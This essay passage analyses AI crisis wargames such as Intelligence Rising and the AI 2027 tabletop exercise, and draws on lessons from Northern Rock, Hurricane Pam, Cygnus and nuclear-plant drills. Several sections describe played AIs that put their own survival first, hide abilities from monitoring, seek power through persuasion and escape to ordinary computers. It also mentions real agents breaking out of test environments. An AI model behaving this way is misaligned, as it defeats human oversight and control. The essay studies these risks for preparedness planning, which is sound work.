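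Whether racing is the better choice depends heavily on what a lab gains by going ahead alone. If racing past a paused rival were worth 9 instead of 7, racing would be better whatever the rival did, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A RAND report models the choice between racing and coordinating using the perceived benefit of being first and the shared danger. It suggests that incentives will keep favouring speed until the parties can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a similar model to risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

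A joint exercise creates a little common knowledge, since two chief executives who attend the same briefing each know what the other has heard. That may do some good, but it makes the exercise easier than a real crisis, when they would be in different buildings hearing different things. Organisers can reduce this problem by putting the teams in separate rooms connected by telephone.

### Intelligence Rising

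The game with the fullest published record is Intelligence Rising, which researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere have developed since 2018. It began as a free-form role play, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The designers later added fixed roles, resources and research options to make sessions more consistent and less dependent on expert facilitators. A session lasts about four hours.

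In the usual version, one team plays the United States, one plays China, and the others play an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). Each team has two or three players. A turn represents two years and works like this:

1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players can describe, such as a recruitment drive, a treaty or a naval blockade. It also divides its AI researchers among projects. It can keep either choice secret.
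3. All teams commit themselves without knowing what the others have chosen for that turn.
4. The facilitator resolves everything at once, using judgement, dice and the teams' scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget, and then narrates what happened.

Technology advances along a "tree" with two lanes, one for language and modelling the world and the other for learning by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. Each lane has several levels, which teams unlock by assigning researchers. At the fourth level they reach "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be one agent pursuing goals or a collection of AI services.

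New products also create "concerns", or harmful side effects, which lower a global stability score unless somebody deals with them. The score starts at 7 out of 10. Everyone loses if it reaches zero or if a team deploys transformative AI that turns out to be unsafe. A team wins by deploying transformative AI safely, or by holding a three-point lead in one of its powers for a full turn.

The facilitator rolls dice to decide whether a deployed system is safe. If several teams deploy on the last turn, which often happens, the facilitator rolls separately for each system, and one failure means a bad ending for everyone. If each roll has a 70% chance of success, the game ends well 70% of the time with one deployment, 49% with two and 34% with three. The rule is a reasonable way to represent the danger, but it guarantees that a good ending is less likely when several teams deploy than when only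 one does.

The game's two-year turns limit what it can show about an intelligence explosion. The fast scenario described earlier lasts twelve months, or half a turn. Players can explore how the world approaches an intelligence explosion, but they never have to choose between stopping immediately and stopping a few days later.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

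When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They spent much of their time telling both governments how important AI safety was, but some ignored it internally until the last turns, or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players already worked on AI risk or were training to.

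In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The attacker was usually a state with its allied company, and it often began by hacking. Some attacks were military, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. The facilitators think the side that is behind feels justified in attacking because, without a treaty protecting its independence, it sees the leader's success as a threat to its existence. They became more worried about war over AI after running the games.

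Teams rarely agreed to slow down. When they signed an agreement, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Government teams tended to respond to earlier problems instead of preparing for the next one, and some were still working on misinformation and data rules when companies were close to transformative AI. By the fourth turn, global stability had typically fallen to 2 or 3.

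In most of the games that ended well, states worked together, and often there was a pause before the final level of technology. Yet no team waited at the moment of deployment, probably because players will accept a pause while the technology is still some way off but not when it is within reach. If so, a lab's board should agree on its stopping point early.

The main weakness of the study is that the three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper with one other author. The fourth author, who had not run any games, led the sessions in which the facilitators compared their recollections. The facilitators had completed a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper includes few counts, so it is hard to know whether "often" means half the games or a quarter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions, both explicitly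 and implicitly, and that their impressions are not independent because they exchanged notes.

The players were also not a representative sample of decision-makers. The list of groups that arranged games includes four AI companies, two insurers, and many students and think-tank staff, but has no category for governments. Another five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take the risks of AI very seriously. Most players came from the United States and Europe, so the observation that "China" behaved more consistently and cautiously than the United States reflects Western players' idea of China.

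The study also excluded all games that used a "policy tree", a menu of government measures that the designers added in 2023 to reflect newer research. The finding that governments struggle to think of good policies therefore comes only from games without this menu. Comparing the two sets of games would show whether officials lack ideas or the will to use them.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The designers built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so players' increased awareness afterwards does little to validate the alarm. The game usefully shows that well-informed people can persuade themselves to race within four hours, but it doesn't show how likely a real race is.

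### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that built the model used to estimate Anthropic's delay, runs an exercise that fits an intelligence explosion much better. The group developed it alongside *AI 2027*, its scenario of self-improving AI. According to the scenario's website, the exercise has been run more than 30 times, with players including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

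The AI 2027 tabletop exercise originally began in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI better than any human programmer and China has stolen a copy. Parzival's invitation to a Munich session, *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, quotes the project's reasons for starting there: it was the last point in the scenario that felt anything like a robust prediction, and governments were unlikely to intervene in a major way before it but would consider extreme measures afterwards.

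The scenario's starting point has since changed. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a version set from January 2028, when a company has an AI that works like a remote employee. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and represents one to three months, and a session lasts three to four hours. Participants play the US government, a leading company's executives and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain.

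Giving the company's executives and its safety team separate roles is an improvement on Intelligence Rising, in which two or three people speak for a whole company. An evaluator can see whether the head of safety manages to stop a launch, which was the key question at several points in 2026. But the announced roles do not include a board of directors, and a single player would represent one poorly. An organiser who wants to test directors would have to add them and let them meet alone.

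According to the project's own summary, most runs end in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything. Governments sometimes fail to react and effectively hand power to the leading company. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war.

### Giving the AI a player

In both the Day After games and Intelligence Rising, AI is something that people build, use or fight. In the AI Futures exercise, a player acts as the AI, which has goals and, at first, a secret.

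*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an afternoon Adler spent in this role. The dozen or so players around the conference table included a US president, a chief of staff and one man representing everyone who works on AI safety. Before play started, Adler rolled dice to decide what the AI valued. The rolls produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. It became more capable every round, including at training its successors.

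In other runs, too, the player draws the AI's goals from a range that includes good ones, bad ones and mixtures. Drawing the goals instead of scripting them prevents players from working them out from the organisers' known opinions. But the endings then depend partly on luck, since a group that checks nothing can win if it draws a friendly AI, and a careful group can lose if it draws a hostile one. Evaluators should therefore judge the decisions and ignore the score, and anyone who reports how often humanity wins should publish the odds of each draw.

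Scenarios in which the AI has mixed motives are more instructive than those in which it is simply a villain. In one run, the AI wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. The American labs' safety tests missed the problem because they were mostly designed to catch flagrant misconduct, which this AI would never have committed. The AI also wanted to follow its developer's published rules, which ranked certain principles first and obedience to the operator's instructions second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American lab, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. An exercise for a board could reuse this scenario almost unchanged, since directors who dismiss a chief executive would face the same question.

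Adler points out that a person cannot play a superintelligence, because its plans would be better than any the player could think of. A game can also overstate an AI's abilities. In the run with the power-seeking AI, the AI gained much of its influence by persuading people, and one player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive. If the facilitator assumes that a very clever AI can talk anyone into anything, the human players will lose whatever they say.

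Designers have suggested ways to narrow the gap. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* discusses The Endgame, a game for about 40 players by D. Scott Phoenix, and proposes keeping the AI's abilities private and unlocking more of them as labs release better models. A commenter suggests letting an online audience play the AI together, because a crowd can consider far more moves than the people in the room. A control team could also have a real language model play the AI. The evidence discussed earlier shows that models are poor substitutes for executives, but using one to play an AI is more plausible. The model might still behave like the rogue AIs in the fiction it learned from, so the team would need to compare its runs with runs in which a human plays the AI.

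### Two runs with opposite endings

One person played two runs of the AI Futures exercise that differed mainly in which government was worried about AI. In the first, the American administration was much more alarmed and competent than the organisers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and humanity won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was alarmed and competent, and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other humans behaved roughly as the organisers expected, and the AIs won easily.

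The difference came from bargaining power. If talks failed, the United States could still win the race and accept some risk of losing control of its AI, so China was happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China made the proposal, it had no such alternative. It could put all its effort into safety and catching up in computing power, but it had nothing to offer a leading country that did not care about the danger. Even trading partners such as Brazil would not back its proposal because they feared opposing Washington.

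These results follow closely from the starting conditions. The organisers gave America more computing power, more influence and, in the first run, a president who wanted to stop. They also started the second run about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build a coalition. One designer thought China could have pressed for a deal earlier and more boldly, and wanted to replay the game. That makes sense, because a single game cannot show whether the result came from a weak position or a cautious player.

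The organisers of the first run assumed that the American president would want a pause, which is the most uncertain part of the problem. The setup also favours the project's own advice. On a Lawfare podcast, the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses its policy roadmap, "AI 2040", in which the United States and China adopt extreme transparency about AI research so that neither feels it has to race. A game in which a wise America leads such an agreement can reveal flaws in the plan, but a success is only weak evidence that the plan would work.

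An organiser could find out which assumption matters most with only a few more sessions. One session could keep the worried China but start play two years before superintelligence. Another could keep the late start but give China as much computing power as America. If China still failed in both, the other side's indifference would have to be the reason.

Another run shows how much a game's result can depend on the players' opinions at the end. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a session in Washington, based on AI 2027, whose players included well-known AI thinkers and former senior officials. When the AI openly went rogue, the players unplugged all the servers internationally. This took a few months, during which a very capable AI escaped to a few ordinary computers. After discussion, the players largely agreed that it would eventually outwit everybody, so they recorded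 a defeat.

They may have been right, and it was a mistake to also switch off every AI that could have helped to find it. But no one played out the months in which the AI was supposed to recover. An AI running on a handful of machines would have little computing power, and people who had just shut down the world's data centres would be looking for it. A sceptical group could have followed the same steps and announced a victory. The useful result is the delay of several months, which an exercise can measure and a government can shorten.

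### Tsunami and the world after AGI

Most of these games end when transformative AI or superintelligence arrives. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game that also covers how countries use the technology. RAND designed Tsunami to explore how developing and deploying AGI would change relations between states. Players act as national leaders who have to fit AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems.

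This is useful in a test for governments, because what leaders expect to happen afterwards affects what they do beforehand. A state that thinks it can live with a rival's AGI has less reason to attack a data centre. In Intelligence Rising, the state that comes second never finds out whether it could have lived with the result. Because Tsunami focuses on states, it is good for studying how Beijing interprets an American breakthrough but poor for learning whether the company that made the breakthrough would obey Washington.

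### Ruling on events nobody has seen

All of these games need someone to decide what happens when players do something new. A military umpire can look up a missile's range, but the facilitator of an AI game might have to decide within two minutes whether a lab's monitoring catches a model that is hiding its abilities, or how long it takes to find every copy of a stolen model.

A commenter on the megagame proposal had tried both The Endgame and the AI Futures exercise. They wanted an accurate response to people's creative strategies, but felt limited by how much time the facilitator had to make "quick ad-hoc calls". They learned about as much from ninety minutes of one game as from more than six hours of the other, which suggests that extra hours don't fix the problem.

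The game designer who wrote the proposal played in a preview of The Endgame and reports that players could declare that they were releasing a new model or launching cyberattacks, but had no way of knowing what the facilitator would allow. The three people playing "the public" launched something like a coup, which nobody resolved. Some players were not sure whether "the AI" was an independent mind or criminals misusing a powerful model. The designer paraphrases Phoenix as wanting the game to be "granular, but not too granular". The designer accepts that it had to be light enough to teach very quickly, but would still limit each side's moves with five resources: chip production, infrastructure, computing power, talent and money.

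Scores and dice make rulings more predictable, as in Intelligence Rising, but whoever sets the odds still has to guess. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with former officials, where the moderator ruled that a block on chip exports had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. The ruling is plausible, but the players learned from it that export controls bring war closer, and they would have learned something different from a moderator with another theory of Beijing's motives.

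Small differences in a facilitator's judgement compound quickly. Suppose players can contain an escaped AI only if five rulings in a row go their way. If the facilitator gives them a 90% chance on each ruling, they succeed in 59% of games. At 80%, they succeed in 33%. Hardly any player would object to 80% instead of 90% on a single ruling.

A commenter on *Wargaming AGI Development* doubts that such games can produce anything useful, because they are much more speculative than military ones. The respondent agrees that they are speculative, but argues that a game lets people explore how several things interact at once, whereas most writing about AI discusses them one at a time. This is a fair argument for using games to explore, though it gives no reason to trust the outcome of any particular game.

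Control teams can do several things to keep their guesses from deciding a test:

- **State the odds before rolling.** Players can then object, and evaluators can record the objection.
- **Ask two experts separately.** If one says 20% and the other 70%, the control team has found a question that needs research, and can play the turn both ways.
- **Use precedents.** AI agents have now broken out of test environments and into another company's systems, so a ruling on an escape no longer has to come from imagination alone.
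- **Keep known facts out of the dice.** Nobody needs to roll to find out whether a board has a quorum or who holds the passwords to a cluster.

Software may help with the workload. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel in which language models can write injects, play roles and evaluate outcomes. Models have no record of a real intelligence explosion to draw on either, so their faster rulings would not necessarily be more accurate. But a control team could have a model apply the same written rules to every group, which would make the groups easier to compare.

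### Which results recur, and which a designer could have built in

Several results turn up in more than one game, and the rules could have helped to produce each of them.

| Result | Where it appeared | What the design contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race and leave safety late | Intelligence Rising. Most AI Futures runs also reach superintelligence | In Intelligence Rising, safe deployment wins the game, and the session ends that afternoon |
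| Theft and cyberattacks | Common in Intelligence Rising, and in every AI Futures run | Intelligence Rising scores cyber power and allows secret moves. The original AI Futures exercise opens with a theft |
| War or attacks between the great powers | Intelligence Rising, some AI Futures runs and The Endgame | Usually only two major states, and a prize that the loser may not share |
| Agreements break down | Intelligence Rising, but not the AI Futures run with a worried America | The facilitator privately invites each party to cheat |
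| Smaller players hardly matter | Intelligence Rising and The Endgame | Teams without advanced AI have few useful actions |

Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation of the AI 2027 exercise for animal campaigners, which the organisers ran in Warsaw with 19 players. The great powers' moves again outweighed everything else. This is only weak support for the earlier result because the organisers started from the same exercise, but it suggests that players representing a regulator or a small country may have little influence. Phoenix removed the European Union from The Endgame after its players found little to do.

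Agreement between the games is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their designers and players come from overlapping circles. The clearest case is AI 2027, which drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and now serves as the starting scenario for later ones. If early players assumed that China would steal the model, that assumption could have entered the scenario and become the starting point for later players.

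Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, to show players that it might surprise them, though that pace turned out to be fairly realistic. Companies outpace governments in most games, but this mostly shows that the rules work as designed.

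The finding that no team delays deployment is more interesting, because it went against what many of the players believed. It also fits worst with what companies did in 2026. OpenAI shelved a finished model after its own tests, and Anthropic kept its Mythos models from general release for months, giving up some of its lead. Neither company thought it had transformative AI, so the cases are not equivalent. Still, the game probably exaggerates how reluctant executives would be to wait, because they have to think about customers, staff and the next year, while a player at the end of an afternoon has only the last turn to consider.

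Two results from Intelligence Rising depend less on the game's rules. The Chinese government and company teams often sat together and planned as one without being told to, though having one company on each side made this natural. Players also neglected their own security and found out near the end that a rival had stolen several turns of work. The rules reward defence as well as attack, so this looks like a real failure of attention, and a lab's leaders could easily make the same mistake.

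The direct way to test whether a race comes from the players' choices or the game's design is to change the rules and play again. An organiser could remove the prize for deploying first and add two turns after deployment, so that teams face the consequences. If teams still rushed to finish, the rules would be a much less likely cause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other groups to build their own games and compare lessons. This would help most if some of those designers expected players not to race.

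## What emergency exercises in other fields found and what was done about it

Nobody has had to manage an intelligence explosion, so we can't yet tell whether the AI exercises have helped. Other fields have a longer record, including several exercises held shortly before an emergency like the one they simulated. Some of the players identified and recorded a fault that mattered in the real emergency, but officials were still working on it when the emergency came.

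### The bank exercise of 2004

In the 2000s, Britain's Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which then regulated banks, shared responsibility for dealing with a failing bank. They began running crisis exercises together in 2004. One of the first examined what they could do if a large bank ran short of cash. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the exercise report noted that the authorities had thought little about how to handle a bank that was insolvent rather than just short of cash, or who would do it. In 2005 they concluded that the law allowed them only to let a bank fail or bail it out, and that these two options would not be enough in a crisis.

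The Treasury gave the problem low priority because the economy was doing well. Two more exercises, in December 2006 and March 2007, led the authorities to take it up again, and in May 2007 they agreed to draft a consultation paper on changing the law. On 14 September customers began queuing outside branches of Northern Rock, the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender. They withdrew £4.6 billion within days, and the Treasury had to guarantee their deposits to end the queues. The authorities published their first discussion paper in October.

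The *Fifth Report* of the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, found that officials had not planned for announcing the guarantee and that the three-way arrangement had no clear leadership. The question of who would be in charge had already come up in the 2004 exercise.

Regulators may even have known which bank to worry about. Cohen and Giles (2009) reported in *Northern Rock risk revealed in 2004* that the 2004 exercise centred on Northern Rock and HBOS, a much larger lender that Northern Rock's failure could have brought down. The regulators decided that they could not force either bank to change, partly because banks with that business model were profitable and growing. Their spokespeople later said that the exercise was meant to uncover weak regulatory practices, not to predict which bank would fail. That describes its purpose fairly, but it doesn't explain why the weak practices were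 still there three years later. Officials worried about a fast-growing AI lab could easily conclude, as the regulators did, that they could not force it to change.

The exercises also failed to reveal that Northern Rock's staff closed accounts by hand. The Treasury learned this in September 2007, when it considered winding the bank down. Repaying all the depositors would have taken 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in about a quarter of cases. A drill at the bank would have exposed the problem, but senior officials discussing options around a table were unlikely to discover it.

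In February 2008, five months after the run on Northern Rock, Parliament gave the Treasury power to take over a failing bank. The Treasury used the new law that September to take over another lender, Bradford & Bingley, and had its deposits sold to a healthy bank within a weekend. The National Audit Office attributes the better preparation to the experience of Northern Rock. The legal reform was evidently possible in months, but the exercises had failed to make it urgent.

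British authorities now rehearse emergencies with the banks. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes a simulation of a major infrastructure failure that the authorities and the financial industry ran together. Including the companies makes it more likely that a participant will know operational details, such as how long it takes to close an account.

### Hurricane Pam

In August 2000, Louisiana asked FEMA to pay for a plan for a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans, after a storm had narrowly missed the city in 1998. The money for an exercise came in 2004, leaving planners only weeks to prepare. That was too little time to write a plan and then test it, as planners normally do, so they designed an exercise in which the players would write the plan.

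From 16 to 23 July 2004, more than 300 people took part in an exercise about a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. They came from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) and five volunteer organisations, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina. Katrina struck 13 months later. FEMA had compared the two storms in a briefing and expected Katrina to be worse.

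To fit the budget, the organisers had dropped six subjects from the exercise, including evacuation before the storm, which witnesses said other studies and plans already covered. Senator Susan Collins said in her opening statement at the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' hearing *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) that they had also excluded the possibility of the levees breaking, and assumed that water would only flow over the top. When Hurricane Katrina came, the levees broke while many thousands of people were still in the city.

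Follow-up was slow. FEMA postponed a session planned for September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of the $1.5 million it had committed to the project by the following summer. When the next session met in July 2005, participants calculated that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers needed to be in place 50 hours before landfall. They judged transport planning to be less than 10% complete. No level of government arranged the buses. A contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina hit.

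The unfinished plan still helped. Doctors used the temporary medical centres that Pam's players had designed, and the Louisiana National Guard applied lessons about distributing food and water. Rescue crews used Pam's method of taking people to the nearest dry ground for others to collect. But there was no transport to collect them, and some people waited for days without food or water. A lab could make a similar mistake by rehearsing how to halt a training run without deciding who then examines the model and who may restart it.

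Lack of attention was probably as much to blame as lack of money. The government was focused on terrorism, and PBS (2006) reports that only two of more than 200 American homeland security exercises in 2004 were about hurricanes.

### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. Over 950 people took part, from the Department of Health, 12 other departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and other bodies, according to the UK Government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017). The exercise found that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", as quoted by The MJ, a magazine for local government.

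The government drew 22 lessons from Cygnus and had fully dealt with eight of them by June 2020. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work. The MJ also reports evidence that central government kept the lessons secret from local government, although councils run social care and would have had to act on some of them. Ministers published the report only in October 2020, after a newspaper obtained a copy.

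The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the American equivalent, Crimson Contagion, as a series of events in 2019. These included a tabletop for HHS staff in January, another for Chicago and Illinois in April, a federal seminar in May and a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August (City of Chicago, 2019). More than a dozen federal agencies took part, along with several states and hospitals. In the scenario, a strain of bird flu had begun to spread between people. Officials declared a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak and expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

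HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) begins its list of findings with legal powers, funding and planning. It is dated January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. The criticism is partly fair, but hardly any government could have passed laws and rebuilt stockpiles in the five months after the exercise. The delay in reporting is a more useful warning for AI labs. If a lab ran an exercise in month seven of the fast scenario described earlier and took five months to write the report, the report would come out as the explosion ended.

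### Failure to act, or the wrong disease

Some of these exercises rehearsed the right hazard and others did not, and the remedies are different. The cases therefore can't all be explained as politicians ignoring a warning from experts.

| Exercise | What players rehearsed | What happened | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bank exercise, 2004 | A large bank short of cash | A large bank ran short of cash | About three years |
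| Hurricane Pam, July 2004 | A slow hurricane floods New Orleans | Nearly the same | 13 months |
| Cygnus, October 2016 | Pandemic influenza | A coronavirus pandemic | Just over three years |
| Crimson Contagion, August 2019 | Pandemic influenza | A coronavirus pandemic | Five months |

In the first two cases, the authorities already knew about the missing law and the missing buses but failed to act. Scenarios that included the levees or an insolvent bank would have helped a little.

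Cygnus had both failures. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) rejects the claim that nobody could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic, because two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had recently caused outbreaks. It calls leaving such a scenario out of the national risk assessments a fundamental error. The assessments did include a new infectious disease, but they assumed that basic contact tracing would contain it. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning office, told the inquiry that multiple pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than the office had. The staff shortage was a real constraint, but two or three short scenarios would surely have taken less staff time than another event for 950 people.

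The timing of the Cygnus scenario may have mattered as much as the choice of virus. Play began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the disease was already everywhere, so nobody had to decide whether to try to stop it. The government's planning also largely took mass illness for granted. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry that officials had not thought enough about how to stop a pandemic "in its tracks". AI companies that rehearse only the political revolt after a catastrophe are making the same mistake, because their exercises start after the most important decision.

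Cygnus was relevant to Covid-19 even though it simulated an influenza pandemic. Officials based the Coronavirus Act of March 2020 on a draft influenza law prepared after the exercise. Plans for absent staff and overwhelmed care homes would also have helped in either pandemic. In February 2016 British health officials had held a small exercise, called Alice, about MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. It raised questions about protective equipment, quarantine and contact tracing, but the government failed to build on its findings.

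An organiser can sort findings in the same way by asking which would still matter if the scenario turned out to be wrong. Not knowing who can halt a training run is a problem in an intelligence explosion, a theft or a false alarm, so a lab should fix this kind of fault first. Monitoring that misses a particular form of deception may be just as serious a fault, but its importance depends much more on the scenario being right.

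Britain held another exercise, Pegasus, on three days in September and October 2025. It involved thousands of people and an invented enterovirus from a fictional island. The government told Parliament that the lessons would apply to other diseases too, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus started with the emergence of the disease and an attempt to contain it.

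The inquiry had recommended a national exercise at least every three years, with a report published within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. The government has promised to publish the Pegasus report in winter 2026, more than a year after the main exercise days (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In its defence, it had planned a final phase, on recovery, for summer 2026, and early findings have already gone into the UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. But it did not accept the inquiry's most important recommendation, an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*), so the departments responsible for fixing the faults will still largely judge whether they have fixed them.

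Real disasters do not guarantee follow-up either. Carrier Management (2014) reports that two years after Superstorm Sandy hit the US east coast, federal agencies had not completed 39 of the 102 corrective actions they had identified in its aftermath. FEMA responded by promising to keep coordinating and collaborating with the other agencies, but a body that can only coordinate can do little when another agency has different priorities.

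### Millennium Challenge and the refloated fleet

In the summer of 2002, the US military spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined computer simulation with live troops and involved about 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle so the Americans could not intercept them. When a US fleet approached, he struck first with missiles and small boats. The simulated attack sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier, and might have killed 20,000 people in a real battle.

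The control team refloated the simulated fleet and continued the game. Van Riper later said that the team also told him to switch on radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and forbade him to fire on aircraft bringing troops ashore. He gave up command of the enemy side and complained that the organisers had scripted the result to support the military's new methods. Vice-Admiral Marty Mayer, of the command that ran the game, denied that anyone had rigged the result. The organisers argued that the event had many purposes, and that live troops were available for only a limited time and could not sit idle because the fleet had sunk.

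The restart was defensible, because ending a three-week event after a few days would have wasted most of what it could teach. The restrictions on Van Riper are harder to defend, since they removed the independent opponent who had just exposed a weakness. In a report released years later, the command acknowledged that controllers had gradually constrained the enemy's choices until they had scripted the outcome. The final American victory is therefore poor evidence for the new methods.

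If the rival team in an AI exercise steals the lab's model in the first hour and the chief executive has cleared a whole day, the control team should be free to announce that play will continue as if the theft had failed. But the theft has to stay in the record as the first result, along with the reason for the restart and any new limits on the rival. It would be sensible to write the restart rules before play and to let someone who does not work for the players decide whether to restart.

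### Able Archer and alarms that people misread

An exercise can also cause the emergency it is meant to prepare for. In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were very poor. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to install new missiles in Europe. Soviet intelligence had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. During the exercise, some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.

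Historians disagree about how alarmed the Soviet leaders were. A US intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that they did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reviewed the same events and thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". Nate Jones, who helped get the board's report released in 2015, thinks the danger was real. Simon Miles, a historian who worked in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, argued in 2020 that Soviet officials followed the exercise closely, understood what it was and did not expect an attack.

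Miles' case seems stronger about the top leadership, because later stories of panic in Moscow rest on weak evidence. The alert of the air units is harder to dismiss. Leonard Perroots, an American general in Germany who saw signs of it, chose not to raise the alert of US forces in response. If he had, each side would have had a real alert to react to. Organisers of AI exercises do not need to settle the argument, since guarding against this kind of mistake takes little effort.

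Two later cases show how easily people confuse exercises with real events. An air defence exercise was under way on 11 September 2001. When air traffic controllers asked the US military that morning for help with a hijacked airliner, the officer who answered said, "Is this real-world or exercise?" In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real missile attack and sent a warning to phones across the state. The drill's recorded message had included the words "this is not a drill". Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction by phone.

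If a message such as "Research is running at eight times its old pace, and we may have lost control of the model" leaked from a lab's exercise, investors might sell and a rival might decide to speed up. Organisers should mark every message as part of the exercise, use separate channels, and agree on a phrase that means a real emergency has interrupted play. If foreign officials might notice the exercise, the government should tell them about it in advance, and the hotline proposed earlier would suit this. In 1986, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to give each other 42 days' notice of large military exercises for much the same reason.

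Labs also have to consider how their own AI systems would respond to an exercise. A monitoring system that reads staff messages could react to a fictional theft by locking real accounts. After processing many exercise messages, it could also discount a real one. A control team can check for both risks beforehand by feeding a few exercise messages to the monitoring system on an isolated network.

### Nuclear plants and exercises with consequences

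American nuclear plants come closest to solving the problem of follow-up. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the authorities were confused about whether to evacuate people nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, then made emergency planning and regular exercises a condition of operating a reactor.

The system has several parts that the exercises described above lacked:

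- Every site holds a major exercise every two years, whether or not anyone in charge currently thinks it is a priority.
- The NRC evaluates the plant's staff, and FEMA evaluates the state and local authorities around it.
- The company can write the scenario, but it has to send it to the NRC at least 60 days ahead.
- FEMA grades what goes wrong. The worst grade, a Level 1 finding, means that the fault could leave the authorities unable to protect the public. They have to correct it within 120 days, usually by repeating that part of the exercise. They have until the next exercise to correct a Level 2 finding.
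- If emergency preparedness is inadequate and nobody has put it right after four months, the NRC decides whether to shut down the reactor.

The threat is credible because governments have kept a plant from operating over emergency planning. Suffolk County in New York decided in 1983 that no plan could safely evacuate the people around the new Shoreham reactor, and refused to take part in emergency planning. The owner finished the plant but never ran it commercially.

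The company also has to criticise its own performance, and NRC inspectors who watch the same exercise compare its review with what they saw. If the review missed a serious fault that the inspectors noticed, the omission can count against the company. The rule gives managers a reason to report faults they might otherwise leave out, and it could work at an AI lab almost unchanged.

For years, emergency exercises at nuclear plants were predictable. Most scenarios built up gradually to a large release of radiation, and experienced players knew what was coming. Since 2011, the NRC has required companies to vary the scenarios over an eight-year cycle. One has to begin at or quickly reach the most serious levels of emergency, and another has to involve little or no release of radiation. The NRC requires both fast and mild scenarios because players otherwise learn what to expect, and AI exercises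 need both for the same reason.

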